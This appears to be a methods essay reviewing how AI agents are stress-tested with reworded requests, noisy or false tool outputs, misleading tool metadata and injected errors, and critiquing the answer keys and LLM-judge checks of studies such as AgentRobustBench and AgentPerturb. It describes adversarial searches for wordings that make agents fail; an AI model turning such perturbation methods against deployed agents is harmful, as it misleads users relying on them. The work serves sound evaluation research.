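The printed example for GAIA does use the naturalistic setting. The original question is how many people live in the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, according to the most recent census. The Eiffel Tower is the only place named, so an agent has to identify the country, then its capital, then the capital's population.

One paraphrase begins "hey so the eiffel tower is in france right?", followed by a request for the population of Paris. The answer is still the population of Paris, but the paraphrase supplies two of the three steps. GAIA grades difficulty partly by the number of steps, with one or two at the easiest level and three to five at the next, so by that count the rewording moves the question down a level. It also changes the most recent census data to "recent census data", so an older figure would now be a reasonable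 answer.

A second paraphrase refers to the "capital city where eiffel tower is", which works only because the tower happens to be in the capital. The same rewording of a question about the Sagrada Família, which is in Barcelona, would refer to a capital city that doesn't exist. The third paraphrase keeps the country, the capital and the most recent census, and is a sound rewording.

Any current model knows that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, so supplying that fact probably makes no difference here. It could matter a great deal in a task where the missing fact takes an hour to find, and a paraphrasing model may also get such a fact wrong.

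Paraphrases that make tasks easier can hide brittleness. Suppose an agent solves 80 of 100 original tasks. After rewording, it fails 8 of those 80 because of the new phrasing, but solves 8 others because the paraphrase revealed a step. The success rate stays at 80% and $R_{\text{prompt}}$ is 1, a perfect score, even though rewording changed the result of 16 tasks. Comparing results task by task would reveal these changes.

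Rabanser and colleagues cap the ratio at 1, which has the opposite effect, because chance can lower a score but never raise it above 1. If rewording doesn't affect an agent at all, but run-to-run variation makes the uncapped ratio 0.96 half the time and 1.04 the other half, the agent's average capped score is 0.98. A score slightly below 1 is therefore to be expected even from a perfectly robust agent.

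Requiring a reworded instruction to be as difficult as the original makes sense only if difficulty is measured independently of the agent under test. Otherwise, any failure after a rewording would count as added difficulty, and the requirement would exclude the failures the test is meant to detect. A tester can count the facts the agent has to look up, the calculations it has to make and the details it has to infer. If those counts are equal and the agent still does worse, the phrasing is the likely cause. If the new version needs an extra inference, the lower score may reflect weaker reasoning instead.

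### Searching for wordings that are hard to follow

*INTENTEST* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025), later published as *TAI3*, generates requests for 80 software functions, such as one that grants a guest access to a smart lock. It then searches for rewordings of these requests that make an agent fail.

Requests can usefully be classified by what the agent should do with them. It should carry out a valid request, reject or question an invalid one, and ask for the missing details of an underspecified one. A correct result can therefore be a refusal or a question. If a rewording moves a request from one class to another, it changes the correct behaviour, even if the customer still wants the same thing.

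Some of the search's strategies seem to do this. One replaces a clear travel class with "vague terms that imply higher comfort". For example, "Book me a business-class seat" might become "book me something more comfortable", which could also mean premium economy or first class. Under Feng and colleagues' classification, the agent should now ask which class the customer wants, but the expected result is still a business-class booking. Another strategy replaces a specific appointment date with a relative one, which is fair only if the agent knows the current date.

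The search asks a language model to discard rewordings that change the intent. It then ranks the remaining ones with a small model, using the score

$$\sum_i \log P(I_i \mid u', I_{<i})$$

Here $u'$ is the new wording and $I_1, I_2, \ldots$ are the successive pieces of a text that states the original intent. A low score means that the small model would be unlikely to recover the intent from the new wording, and the program tests the lowest-scoring requests first. But a request can score low because it is hard to follow or because the rewording changed what the customer is asking for. If the first check misses a request whose meaning has changed, the ranking tends to make the program test it early, much as TextFooler's search benefited from meaning-changing swaps that its filters had missed.

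Feng and colleagues tested agents running GPT-4o mini, an older and weaker model, on groups of valid requests. In 55% to 72% of the groups, depending on the domain, at least one of a few attempts exposed an error, so these figures are not failure rates for ordinary rewordings. Their instructions to the rewording model required only that a person could work out the true intent "after careful reasoning". Such requests are a legitimate way to look for an agent's limits, but a failure on one doesn't show that the agent is sensitive to phrasing alone.

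### When the answer key does not fit the new wording

An accurate rewording can still conflict with the grader's answer key. In *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025) reworded 200 requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark that requires a model to choose a function and fill in its parameters. The grader compares the model's call with a key that lists the accepted values for each parameter.

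All nine models did worse after the rewording. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell the least, from 91.5% to 84.5%, and the score of IBM's small Granite 3.1 model fell the most, from 94.5% to 77.0%. Newer models have replaced all nine, but the reason for the drop is still useful to know.

One request was for the humidity in "Miami,Florida" over the next seven days, and the rewording changed the location to "Miami,FL". Models then passed the location as "Miami, FL". This correctly names the city, but the grader marked the call wrong because the answer key listed only "Miami", "Miami, Florida" and "FL". It would have accepted "FL" alone, which is the entire state.

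Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor report that 70% to 90% of the errors after rewording were mismatched parameter values, and they conclude that the grader caused most of the failures. That conclusion depends on how many of the mismatches were false alarms, which they don't report.

Llama 3.1 70B failed 7 of the 200 original requests and 35 of the reworded ones, a drop of 14 percentage points in its success rate. If 70% to 90% of those 35 failures were mismatched values, there were between 25 and 31 mismatches. If all the mismatches were false alarms, only 4 to 10 real failures would remain, and the model would have done about as well as on the original requests. The whole drop would be real if none of them were false alarms. The published figures fit either extreme.

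A mismatched value can also be the model's error. In another part of the study, Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor kept the original requests but gave the models extra tools similar to the correct one. Wrong parameter values made up between 23% and 71% of the resulting failures, depending on the model, and they treat these as genuine errors. To classify a mismatch, someone has to check the value against what the function accepts. For example, failing a model for "Miami, FL" is a false alarm if the weather function accepts that value, but if the function's description asks for the full name of the state, the model ignored an instruction.

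The study used only the benchmark's first stage. The second stage runs the calls in a simulated environment and might have settled some of these cases. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor suggest replacing exact matching with a measure of semantic similarity. That would probably accept "Miami, FL", but it might accept a similar-looking name for the wrong place, since embeddings often miss small changes that matter. Converting each place name to a unique identifier before comparing would be safer.

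The rewordings seem to have been fairly accurate. Llama 3.1 70B wrote them under instructions to preserve the meaning, including all numbers and names, and one of the researchers read 50 and found no changes of meaning. If those 50 were a random sample, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%, or 12 of the 200 requests. Changed meaning is therefore unlikely to explain all 28 of Llama's additional failures, but it could explain some.

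Even the model example of a safe rewording slightly changes the meaning. The original asks for the value of a $200,000 property after five years at "an annual depreciation rate of 3%". This could mean 3% of the original price each year, which leaves $170,000, or 3% of the remaining value, which leaves about $171,747. The new version says the asset "loses 3 percent of its worth each year", which favours the second reading. The grade is unaffected because the function takes the same price, rate and number of years either way. The rewording is therefore outcome-preserving for this task, but a grader that checked the final amount might need a different answer key.

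### Errors in the original tasks

The original task can be faulty too. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks because Cuadron and colleagues (2025) had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous requests. In Rabanser and colleagues' comparison, every agent was clearly more accurate on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set, but robustness did not consistently improve.

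Arithmetic may explain part of this. Suppose that 40% of tasks have a wrong answer key and that the agent always fails them. On the sound tasks, it succeeds 80% of the time with the original wording and 72% with the paraphrases. Over the full set, the rates are 48% and 43.2%. The ratio of the paraphrase rate to the original rate is 0.9 in both cases, but the drop shrinks from 8 percentage points to 4.8, so a tester who reports only the drop will underestimate the effect of rewording.

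Ambiguous requests are more troublesome because agents don't fail on them every time. Suppose a customer asks for "the next flight on Friday", which could mean the next flight to leave on a Friday or the one after the flight already booked. The answer key allows only one reading. If the original wording leads the agent to that reading and a paraphrase leads it to the other, the test records a failure caused by rewording, even though both readings were reasonable. A tester therefore has to settle what the original request means before judging whether a paraphrase preserves it.

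## When a changed tool output or description still leaves the same task

A tool output is evidence of how things stand, so changing it can change the right action even though the customer wants the same thing. For example, if the customer wants a Friday flight that leaves before noon and costs no more than $300, and the search tool lists the 11:15 at $280, the agent should book it. If the tester changes the listed fare to $320, no flight on the list meets the customer's conditions, and an agent that believes the list should book nothing. But the fare in the booking system is still $280, so the grader counts a reservation on the 11:15 as correct.

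Tool descriptions are also evidence about what a tool does, what it costs and which arguments it accepts. A tester who edits any of this text has to leave the agent with the same task and enough true information to do it. The table sorts such edits into four kinds, using the 11:15 flight as an example.

| Kind of change | Example | Same information? | What a good agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another form | "11:15" becomes "11:15 AM" | Yes | Books the flight |
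| Less information | The fare disappears | No | Looks up the fare or asks |
| Irrelevant addition | A paragraph about airport lounges | Yes, with extra text | Ignores the addition and books |
| False information | $280 becomes $320 | No | Checks, if it has a reason to doubt the fare |

### Edits that only look like a change of form

Most tools return data as JSON, a format in which each value usually has a name. The order of named fields means nothing, so a tool can put the fare before or after the departure time. In a list without names, only the order shows what each value means. For example, Boston's coordinates are 42.36 and −71.06, with latitude first, and swapping them gives a point in Antarctica.

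Shuffling search results leaves some tasks the same and changes others. If every flight result shows its fare, an agent can find the cheapest one in any order. But web search engines rank pages by relevance, often without showing a score, so shuffling their results removes information the agent had and may lead it to open a poor page first. Shuffling does more damage if the tool then shows only the first ten of 200 results, because the one the agent needs may not be among them.

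A new date format can be as ambiguous in a tool output as in an instruction, but the rest of the output may show which date is meant, so a tester has to judge the whole output. Suppose 2026-03-04, which is 4 March, becomes 04/03/2026, which could also be read as 3 April. If the output also lists 25/03/2026, the day must come first. If it gives the weekday, "Wednesday" fits only 4 March.

Replacing a null with a zero adds a false fact. In JSON, null marks a value that is missing or doesn't apply. A null baggage fee may mean the airline hasn't published one, while a fee of 0 means bags travel free. An agent with a $300 limit should look up the fee if it is null but has no reason to if it is 0.

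Renaming a parameter is harmless if the tester changes both the tool's description and the program behind it. If only the description changes, an agent that follows it sends a call that the program doesn't accept. An error message that names the expected parameter lets the agent recover in one step. But some programs silently ignore parameters they don't recognise, so a flight search with a renamed date parameter may return flights for every day without any sign of a problem. Rabanser and colleagues make several changes of this kind to the agent's environment, and whether those test items are fair depends on these details.

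### Same meaning or merely solvable

An edit to tool text is meaning-preserving if competent readers would draw the same conclusions from both versions. It is solvability-preserving if the task can still be solved, which is a weaker condition. Deleting the fare from search results changes their meaning, but the task is still solvable if another tool can look up the fare.

If an agent fails after a change that preserves meaning, the form of the text probably caused the failure. If the change altered the meaning but left the task solvable, the agent failed to notice a problem or to recover from it. That may be a serious weakness in an agent that issues refunds, but it is different from being sensitive to wording.

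Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentNoiseBench*, add noise to user messages and tool outputs in existing benchmarks, and aim to keep every task solvable. In their example, a customer asks how many suitcases a reservation allows, and the clean tool output lists one bag. They print five noisy versions of this output:

- A server error replaces the record.
- Some fields are missing, but the number of bags remains.
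- Log entries and other clutter surround the record.
- A note adds that passengers on similar routes can often bring extra bags free of charge.
- The record lists three bags instead of one, and a first-class cabin instead of economy.

The versions with missing fields, clutter and the misleading note still contain the correct number. An agent can recover from the server error if a second call works. But when the output wrongly gives the number as "three", an agent that answers "three" has read it correctly. To get the right answer, it would have to call the tool again or find another source, and the example shows neither a second source nor a reason to look for one.

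A language model $\mathcal{G}$ generates the noise by following a prompt $\theta$. Wang and colleagues adjust the prompt to do as much damage as possible to a reference agent, such as one running OpenAI's o3, and then use it for every agent they test:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{deg}}(A_{\text{ref}}, \mathcal{G}(x;\theta)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{I}_{\text{solvable}}(\mathcal{G}(x;\theta)) = 1$$

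Here $x$ is the clean text, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{deg}}$ is the drop in the reference agent's performance, and $\mathbb{I}_{\text{solvable}}$ equals 1 if the agent can still solve the task. Making a task impossible is the surest way to lower an agent's performance, so the result depends on the solvability check as heavily as TextFooler's result depended on its own check. Wang and colleagues don't describe how they decide whether a task is solvable.

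Wang and colleagues tested 24 models, whose accuracy fell by 20.8% on average under noise. Noisy tool outputs did more harm than noisy user messages. On customer-service tasks from the successor to τ-bench, GPT-5.2 succeeded 81% of the time without noise, 72% with noisy user messages and 61% with noisy tool outputs. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can repair a garbled request using general knowledge but can't guess what is in a database. That is plausible, but if the agent can't find out what is in the database, the task may be unsolvable.

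Their results for false tool outputs leave the same doubt. No model lost more than 3 percentage points on the airline tasks, but all 16 models in the detailed results lost between 21 and 28 points on the retail tasks, even though their clean success rates ranged from 57% to 85%. The published averages fit two explanations. The models may all have relied on false retail data to about the same degree, or the false data may have removed the only route to the answer in about a third of the tasks that the models could otherwise solve.

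### What a verifier has to check

Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) set out much more explicit conditions in *AgentPerturb*. They edit one of four targets: the user's request, the written procedures for a job, the context carried over from an earlier conversation, or the tool contract, which covers the tools' names, descriptions and argument formats. Each edit removes needed information, adds irrelevant information or introduces an error, which gives 12 combinations of target and change. They do not edit the outputs that tools return during a run.

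One language model writes the edit, and another acts as verifier. The verifier compares the edited task with the original and accepts it only if it passes four checks:

- Only the chosen target has changed.
- The goal is the same. An edit fails if it makes a different answer correct.
- The task is solvable. The agent can recover any missing information from the remaining material or by asking, all needed facts survive any additions, and any error is "detectable or repairable" during the task.
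- The edited task still runs.

If an edit fails any check, the program discards it and generates another. For a test that reuses the original answer key, these checks are much better suited than a similarity score, because the verifier has to look for a route to the answer. But an agent may be unable to detect an error that it could repair. For example, a procedure might send the agent to an old price list that looks current. The agent could find the new one by searching every folder, but it may have no reason to search.

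Xu and colleagues don't report how many edits the verifier rejected or how often people agreed with its decisions. One of their illustrations would fail the check on the goal. In it, a programmer asks for a code change on the "main" branch, or line of development, and the edit replaces "main" with "release". An agent that changes the release branch has followed the edited request. But the illustration is schematic, and their instructions for writing edits forbid changing what a name refers to, so the test set may contain no edits like this.

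### Scoring a task with a missing fact

Removing a fact can change what the agent should do first. One of the tasks asks how much value an acquisition would add to the buying company. Investors value the buyer at 17.1 times its yearly earnings, the buyer is paying 4.5 times the earnings of the company it acquires, and those earnings are $466 million. If the market values the acquired earnings as highly as the buyer's own, the added value in millions of dollars is

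$$(17.1 - 4.5) \times 466 = 5{,}871.6$$

Xu and colleagues deleted the figure 17.1 from notes carried over from an earlier conversation. They kept 5,871.6 as the correct answer but added a recovery rule in which the agent asks for the missing figure and a simulated user supplies it.

Without asking, the agent multiplied 4.5 by 466 and answered 2,097.0, the price of the acquisition. It is fair to count this as a failure, because the request to hold the buyer's multiple constant suggested that the agent needed that multiple, and the 17.1 appeared twice in a slide deck it could read. The edit changed the meaning of the notes, but the correct answer stayed the same and the agent could still work it out.

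The scoring rule is less clear. Xu and colleagues write that the agent must now ask for the multiple before reaching the answer, but an agent that found the 17.1 in the slides would not need to ask. Requiring a question would fail an agent that had solved the problem unaided. Xu and colleagues also state that each benchmark's own grader scores both versions of a task, which suggests that a correct number is enough.

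If the files did not contain the missing fact, the test would need the simulated user. Without one, the agent could only report that it lacked the figure, and a grader checking for 5,871.6 would record a false alarm.

### How much the edits cost

Xu and colleagues tested ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents contains professional work in banking, consulting and law, graded with partial credit. Toolathlon contains long tasks across several software applications, graded pass or fail. Each task had 12 edited versions, so each model had 300 edited runs per benchmark. The table gives scores out of 100 and losses as a percentage of the clean score.

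| Model | APEX-Agents, clean | Edited | Loss | Toolathlon, clean | Edited | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 5.7% | 34.0 | 29.7 | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 15.8% | 32.0 | 28.3 | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 4.4% | 32.0 | 24.1 | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 | 21.4 | 23.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 | 23.0 | 28.1% |
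| Kimi-K2.6 | 68.0 | 58.4 | 14.1% | 24.0 | 16.4 | 31.7% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 | 54.1 | 15.5% | 16.0 | 8.3 | 48.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 | 36.4 | 43.1% | 12.0 | 7.1 | 40.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 | 52.3 | 27.4% | 16.0 | 7.1 | 55.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 | 33.3 | 40.5% | 24.0 | 18.7 | 22.1% |
| Average | 70.3 | 55.0 | 21.8% | 25.0 | 18.4 | 26.4% |

Scores fell by under 7 points on Toolathlon and about 15 on APEX-Agents, although the relative loss was larger on Toolathlon. General ability predicted the losses only weakly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are one point apart on an index of overall capability, but on APEX-Agents Pro lost 4.4% and Flash lost 46.6%.

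The figures for single models could change a lot by chance because each model attempted each clean task only once. Qwen3.8-Max's clean score of 12 on Toolathlon comes from three successes in 25 tasks. With one fewer success, its clean score would have been 8 and its loss 11% instead of 41%. The averages over ten models are steadier, although all ten models were tested on the same few tasks.

These averages also mix different abilities, such as asking for missing facts, ignoring clutter and catching errors. In Xu and colleagues' breakdown of the results for five models, removing information from the user's request did by far the most harm on Toolathlon, while adding irrelevant information did the most harm on APEX-Agents. The APEX-Agents result is better evidence of a weakness in handling text, because the needed facts were all still there. But this holds only if the additions are truly irrelevant.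 One of the illustrations leaves an obsolete review procedure beside the current one, and an agent that can't tell which is current may follow the wrong rule.

For one model, Hunyuan-3-High, Xu and colleagues also compared different edits to the tool contract. Rewriting a tool's description lowered the success rate by 21.1 percentage points, while adding a fake tool lowered it by 4.3 and removing a real tool by 5.3. One rewritten description wrongly stated that a file reader could open only certain types of file. Xu and colleagues suggest that false descriptions do more harm because they trigger no error message to warn the agent. But each group contained only about 20 edits, so the differences amount to a net loss of four successes for rewritten descriptions and one for each of the other two edits.

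Finally, Xu and colleagues read 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash had succeeded on the clean task and failed on an edited version. In 27, the model never noted that anything might be wrong, and it never raised the possibility in any of the 30 that someone had altered its inputs. In 13, its first error was to accept a corrupted value and use it in later steps. Whether it should have raised doubts depends on the clues it had, which they didn't record. They also looked only at failures, so the audit can't show whether the model expressed more doubt when it recovered.

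### Which tool is right on what the agent can see

Tool descriptions matter most when an agent has to choose between similar tools. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) applied 22 types of perturbation to 199 tasks from five benchmarks and tested 21 models. In each task, a model chooses a tool and fills in its arguments. Twenty of the models were open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the other was OpenAI's o4-mini, so all of them are well behind today's best models.

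| What changes | Types | Usual loss in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Typos and reworded text | 4 | Under 5 |
| Extra tools with the same name or a similar function | 6 | 10 to 20 |
| Misleading tool metadata | 6 | About 40 |
| An error after the first tool call | 6 | About 30 |

The small loss from noisy or reworded text is an average over four changes, including rewordings that a language-model judge rated as faithful when it checked a sample. Typos lowered o4-mini's score by 9 points and reworded requests lowered it by 8.5, while reworded tool descriptions made almost no difference.

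The size of the loss from misleading metadata is uncertain. Zhou and colleagues could apply each metadata change to only some of the tasks, 116 on average, but they measured the loss from a model's clean accuracy on all 199. If those 116 tasks were harder than the rest, their difficulty accounts for part of the loss.

In four of the six metadata tests, the tester adds a near-copy of the correct tool, and the original remains the right choice. The tester may also add a line to the request asking for the cheapest or quickest option, and the tools' descriptions give costs or response times. The copy's name may end in "_Budget" even though its description lists a higher cost. Zhou and colleagues found that models often chose a tool based on its name. This is a fair test if the descriptions show which tool is cheaper, because the agent then has all the information it needs. The printed examples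 leave out the descriptions, so a reader can't check this for individual items.

The other two tests add a copy of the tool with an abbreviated name and make the copy the correct answer. In one example, the request was "What is the capital of Brazil?" The model called `country_info.capital` with Brazil as the country, which was correct in the clean task. That tool was still on the list, but the answer key now required `cou_info.cap`, so the grader recorded a failure.

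Zhou and colleagues call this name bias, because the model could have identified the intended tool from its description. But the request doesn't mention cost or speed, so the model had no instruction to prefer the copy, even if the description presented it as cheaper or faster. As far as the example shows, either tool would have returned Brasília, so the failure looks like a false alarm.

These two tests account for much of the reported loss. o4-mini lost about 60 points on each of them and between 10 and 16 on each of the other four tests. Leaving the two out reduces its average loss on metadata from 33 points to 13. Across all 21 models, the average loss falls from about 41 points to about 31. The remaining loss is still large and is mostly among small models.

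Zhou and colleagues also trained a small model on altered examples, including both kinds of abbreviated tool. Afterwards, it chose correctly in only 12% and 14% of cases in the two tests with abbreviated names, compared with 39% to 46% in the other four metadata tests. The model may have been too small to use the descriptions well, or the descriptions may have given no usable reason to choose the abbreviated tool.

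Zhou and colleagues defend their design by arguing that every type of perturbation reflects a problem in deployed systems. They link each type to a bug report on GitHub or to published research. In one report, a misleading description of a filter led a server to return all its records instead of the requested subset. In another, a database server offered nine similar tools with vague descriptions, and models kept picking the wrong one. The fix was to add notes on when not to use each tool. They also cite a study in which rewording a tool's description changed how often models used it by up to a factor of ten.

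This is a good case for testing misleading metadata, but a realistic perturbation can still have a wrong answer key. In the filter example, someone received the wrong records, whereas both Brazil tools appear to give the right answer. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they found no bug report exactly matching the abbreviated names and built those tests from related problems. A tester could make the choice of tool matter by stating in the original tool's description that its data is out of date, and then grade the agent's answer.

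### When an error message changes the right next step

In the tests with tool errors, Zhou and colleagues intercept the model's first call and return an error message. The model passes if it makes the correct call on its next turn. That is a reasonable standard after a timeout, at least for a simple lookup. If the call was a payment, the agent should check whether the payment has already gone through before trying again.

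An immediate retry is the wrong response to two of the six error messages. One is for invalid or expired credentials, where sending the same call again is pointless and a good agent would ask the user for new ones. The other appears when the agent has used up its requests for that minute. Retrying immediately would exceed the limit, but an agent that stops to explain the delay gets no credit.

o4-mini's results differed sharply between these messages. Its clean accuracy was 71%, and it still made the correct call 62% of the time after a timeout and 67% after a garbled response. After the credentials error the figure was under 10%, and after the rate limit it was 7%. Without those two messages, its average loss from tool errors falls from 28 points to 10. These figures fit a model that reads the error and acts on it, but they would look the same if the model had simply given up, and only its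 replies could settle which it did.

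## How to check rewordings with language models and human raters

Reading every reworded task is slow, so testers increasingly use language models to do it. Zhou and colleagues did this for AgentRobustBench and published the rating scale, the scores and the worst examples, so readers can see what such a check establishes.

### An audit by one language model

An LLM judge is a large language model asked to rate or verify a text. The judge for AgentRobustBench was OpenAI's GPT-5.4. It read random pairs of original and changed text, 50 for each of four kinds of change, and scored each pair on this scale:

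- 5 means identical intent and information.
- 4 means a small loss of wording that would not change the correct tool call.
- 3 means the same intent, but "a parameter or constraint became ambiguous".
- 2 means the intent shifted, and the original tool call may no longer be clearly right.
- 1 means the change broke the intent.

| What changed | Pairs scored | Average | Scored 3 | Scored 2 or less |
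|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos in the request | 50 | 4.94 | 1 | 0 |
| Reworded request | 50 | 5.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Reworded tool description | 50 | 4.98 | 0 | 0 |
| Reworded parameter description | 46 | 4.72 | 3 | 0 |

Zhou and colleagues count only scores of 2 or less as shifted intent. Since no pair scored that low, they conclude that the changes preserved intent. But a rewording that scores 3 can also invalidate a test item. If a parameter is ambiguous, more than one call may be reasonable, and the answer key may accept only one.

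In the typo pair that scored 3, for example, a user wants to register a hospital appointment, and the typos changed the names to "Jonh" and "Dr. Smmith", although the instructions for writing typos had ruled out changes to proper nouns. It would be sensible for an agent to copy the patient's name as the user typed it, but the agent would then fail, because the grader for that task requires text values to match exactly except for capitalization.

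In one of the parameter pairs, "standard deviation" became "variance measure". The variance is the square of the standard deviation, so an agent asked for a standard deviation of 3 might pass the value 9. Whether this change matters depends on the task. The same list also described tools for hotels and personality traits, and a request about hotels would not use the random-number tool.

### How much a clean sample shows

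A sample of 50 with no invalid items leaves room for quite a few in the full set. If a share $p$ of all items is invalid, the chance that $n$ random items contain none is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still produce a clean sample at least 5% of the time is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For $n = 50$ this is 0.058. A clean sample of 50 therefore allows a true rate of about 6% at 95% confidence.

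| Items checked | Highest rate allowed if none is invalid | If one is invalid |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

How many items to check depends on the size of the effect. In AgentRobustBench, typos and rewordings together lowered o4-mini's success rate, which was 71% on the clean tasks, by an average of 4.9 percentage points. If 5.8% of the changed tasks were invalid and o4-mini failed all of them, that alone would lower its success rate by about 4 points. The audit's 50 pairs of each kind are too few to rule this out, though the audit doesn't show that it happened.

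If a rating of 3 counts as invalid, the invalid rate is higher for parameter descriptions. Three of 46 are then invalid (6.5%), and the same kind of calculation gives an upper limit of about 16%.

All these limits also assume that the judge recognises every invalid item. If it catches only 80% of them, finding none in a sample of 50 allows a true rate of up to $0.058 / 0.8$, or 7.3%. Checking more pairs doesn't correct for this, because the judge will keep missing the same kinds of invalid item.

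### How language models compare with people

The closest comparison with human raters uses exam-style questions rather than agent instructions. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered questions from well-known benchmarks and checked whether each change removed or altered information so that the stored answer was no longer correct. They focused on four risky types of change, which were typos, deleted function words, merged words and split words. For each type on each of six benchmarks, three experts judged 35 pairs of original and altered questions (840 in total), and GPT-5 judged 100 (2,400 in total). GPT-5 flagged five pairs because the change had damaged a phrase like "greater than" or removed a small word, such as "of", that linked two quantities.

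The experts and GPT-5 agreed 94% of the time, which Romanou and colleagues call strong. But GPT-5 flagged only 0.2% of pairs. If it flagged a similar share of the experts' sample, nearly all the disagreements would be pairs that the experts flagged and GPT-5 passed, and these would make up more than 5% of the sample. A judge that passed every pair would then have agreed with the experts almost as often. GPT-5's ratings are also the source of the headline figure that 99.8% of the changes preserved the crucial information. The experts' own figure was probably nearer 94%.

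A gap of that size matters for interpreting the benchmark results. The word-level change with the largest effect lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points across the benchmarks. Some of that drop may come from questions that people considered damaged, though a model can often answer a damaged question anyway.

A judge can also be too strict. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), the smaller model GPT-5.6 Luna checked about 127,000 negated questions. One criterion was scope, meaning whether the negation applied to the whole original question or only altered part of it. Luna failed 17% of the questions on scope, and 84% of those failures used the word "never". Its stated reason was that "never" adds a claim about time. The difference matters when a shop is "not open" rather than "never open", but it hardly matters in many questions. In a comparison of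 human and model verdicts on 240 questions, the verdict on scope was unanimous for only 77%. Strictness does less harm than leniency in an agent test because it discards good items instead of creating false alarms, but it can remove a whole type of wording from the test.

What the judge is asked may matter more than which model is used. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) altered one sentence in passages from Wikipedia by inserting "not", swapping "and" with "or", or replacing a name. They then asked seven models to score how similar the two versions were in meaning, from 0 to 100. When the passage was a single sentence, the average score for a sentence and its negation was between 18 and 52, depending on the model. In passages of 15 to 19 sentences, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99% of the pairs with a negated sentence at 90 or more, while the older GPT-4o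 scored 16% of them that high.

Sol's scores are reasonable as ratings of overall similarity, since a text with 18 of 19 sentences unchanged could fairly get a 95. But an agent's instructions may also run to 19 sentences, and one added "not" can turn a permitted refund into a forbidden one. A tester who accepts every rewording scored above 90 would accept nearly all such reversals.

Every model scored swaps between "and" and "or" most leniently. A rule that a refund requires a receipt *and* a manager's approval is much stricter than one that requires only one of them, yet the open model Gemma 4 put 75% of these swaps in a band reserved for "completely equivalent" texts. Wording the rubric around equivalence instead of shared topics did lower Gemma's average score for negation from 81 to 64. Aksoy and colleagues had no human ratings for comparison and didn't ask the models whether the correct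 action had changed. The models might do much better on that question.

None of these studies reports separate error rates for changes to numbers, negation and scope in agent instructions. A tester has to measure those rates for the judge and prompt they are using, on pairs of instructions for which the correct verdict is known.

### Adversarial GLUE

An early project, *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), built a test set for language classifiers from 14 kinds of attack and human-written challenge, and used crowd workers to filter the output of the automatic attacks. To qualify, workers had to get at least 85% of 20 practice items right. Five qualified workers then labeled each altered text, doing the same task as the classifier. The text stayed in the set only if at least four of them chose the same label and it matched the original one.

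Before annotators saw the attacks' output, two automatic filters discarded texts that did not also fool two other models and texts with more than 15% of their words changed. These filters removed between 77% and 85% of the word-swapping and typo attacks' output, depending on the task. A text that fails to fool a second model may have kept its meaning perfectly. The headline result, that around 90% of the output either changed the meaning or misled the annotators, includes the filtered texts and so overstates what people found.

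Workers rejected between 53% and 71% of the texts that reached them. The rates differed by attack in the direction earlier studies would suggest. On single-sentence film reviews, workers rejected 63% of TextFooler's texts but only 22% of those from TextBugger, which makes typos.

Even these rates include some noise from the raters. On unaltered texts, a qualified worker chose the correct label between 80% and 89% of the time, depending on the task. If workers make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least four of five choose the correct label is

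$$a^5 + 5a^4(1-a)$$

where $a$ is one worker's accuracy. This gives 75% for an accuracy of 80.4% and 91% for 89.2%. Between 9% and 25% of perfectly good texts would therefore fail the same rule. Wang and colleagues could have measured this directly by mixing unaltered texts into the batches.

### What raters should see and answer

The earlier booking request, which only the 11:15 flight on Friday satisfies, can show how to apply these findings to an agent test.

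The most direct check is to have people solve the task. One group reads the original request and another reads the reworded one. Neither group sees the other version, the answer key or any agent's result, but both get the list of flights and the company's rules, because the correct booking depends on them. Each rater writes down every result that would be correct, including asking the customer a question or refusing the request. Workers did this for labels in Adversarial GLUE, as did those who found the false alarms in Huang and colleagues' study.

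If the rewording says "around noon" instead of "before noon", some raters will choose the 11:15, some will choose the cheaper 12:20, and some will accept both. This disagreement shows the tester that the answer key no longer fits the reworded task. If raters who read the *original* also disagree, the task was ambiguous before anyone reworded it. Raters who saw both versions would tend to read "around noon" as "before noon", so the tester would miss the problem.

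If the results match, the rewording preserves the outcome, which is enough for measuring success. But to attribute a failure to phrasing alone, a tester also needs people to compare the two texts.

For that comparison, raters should answer a separate question about each goal, limit and permission. In the early attack studies, ratings were much higher when raters judged general similarity than when they judged meaning. The long passages in Aksoy and colleagues' test also show that an overall score can easily hide one reversed sentence. For the booking, raters would check whether the new version still tells the agent to cancel Thursday, to book and not just search, to choose Friday, to leave before noon and to stay within $300. Finally, they would check whether it permits or requires anything extra.

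Raters also need to know what counts as a change in meaning. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) told native speakers to reject a paraphrase if it flipped a negation, changed a number, changed or omitted a name or date, reversed a comparison, swapped the subject and object, or altered the modality, such as "must" becoming "may". A different style or word order was not enough to reject it. If a paraphrase failed, the rater wrote a corrected version, which the researchers marked as a human correction. Correcting failed paraphrases keeps difficult tasks in the test, not only those that are easy to paraphrase.

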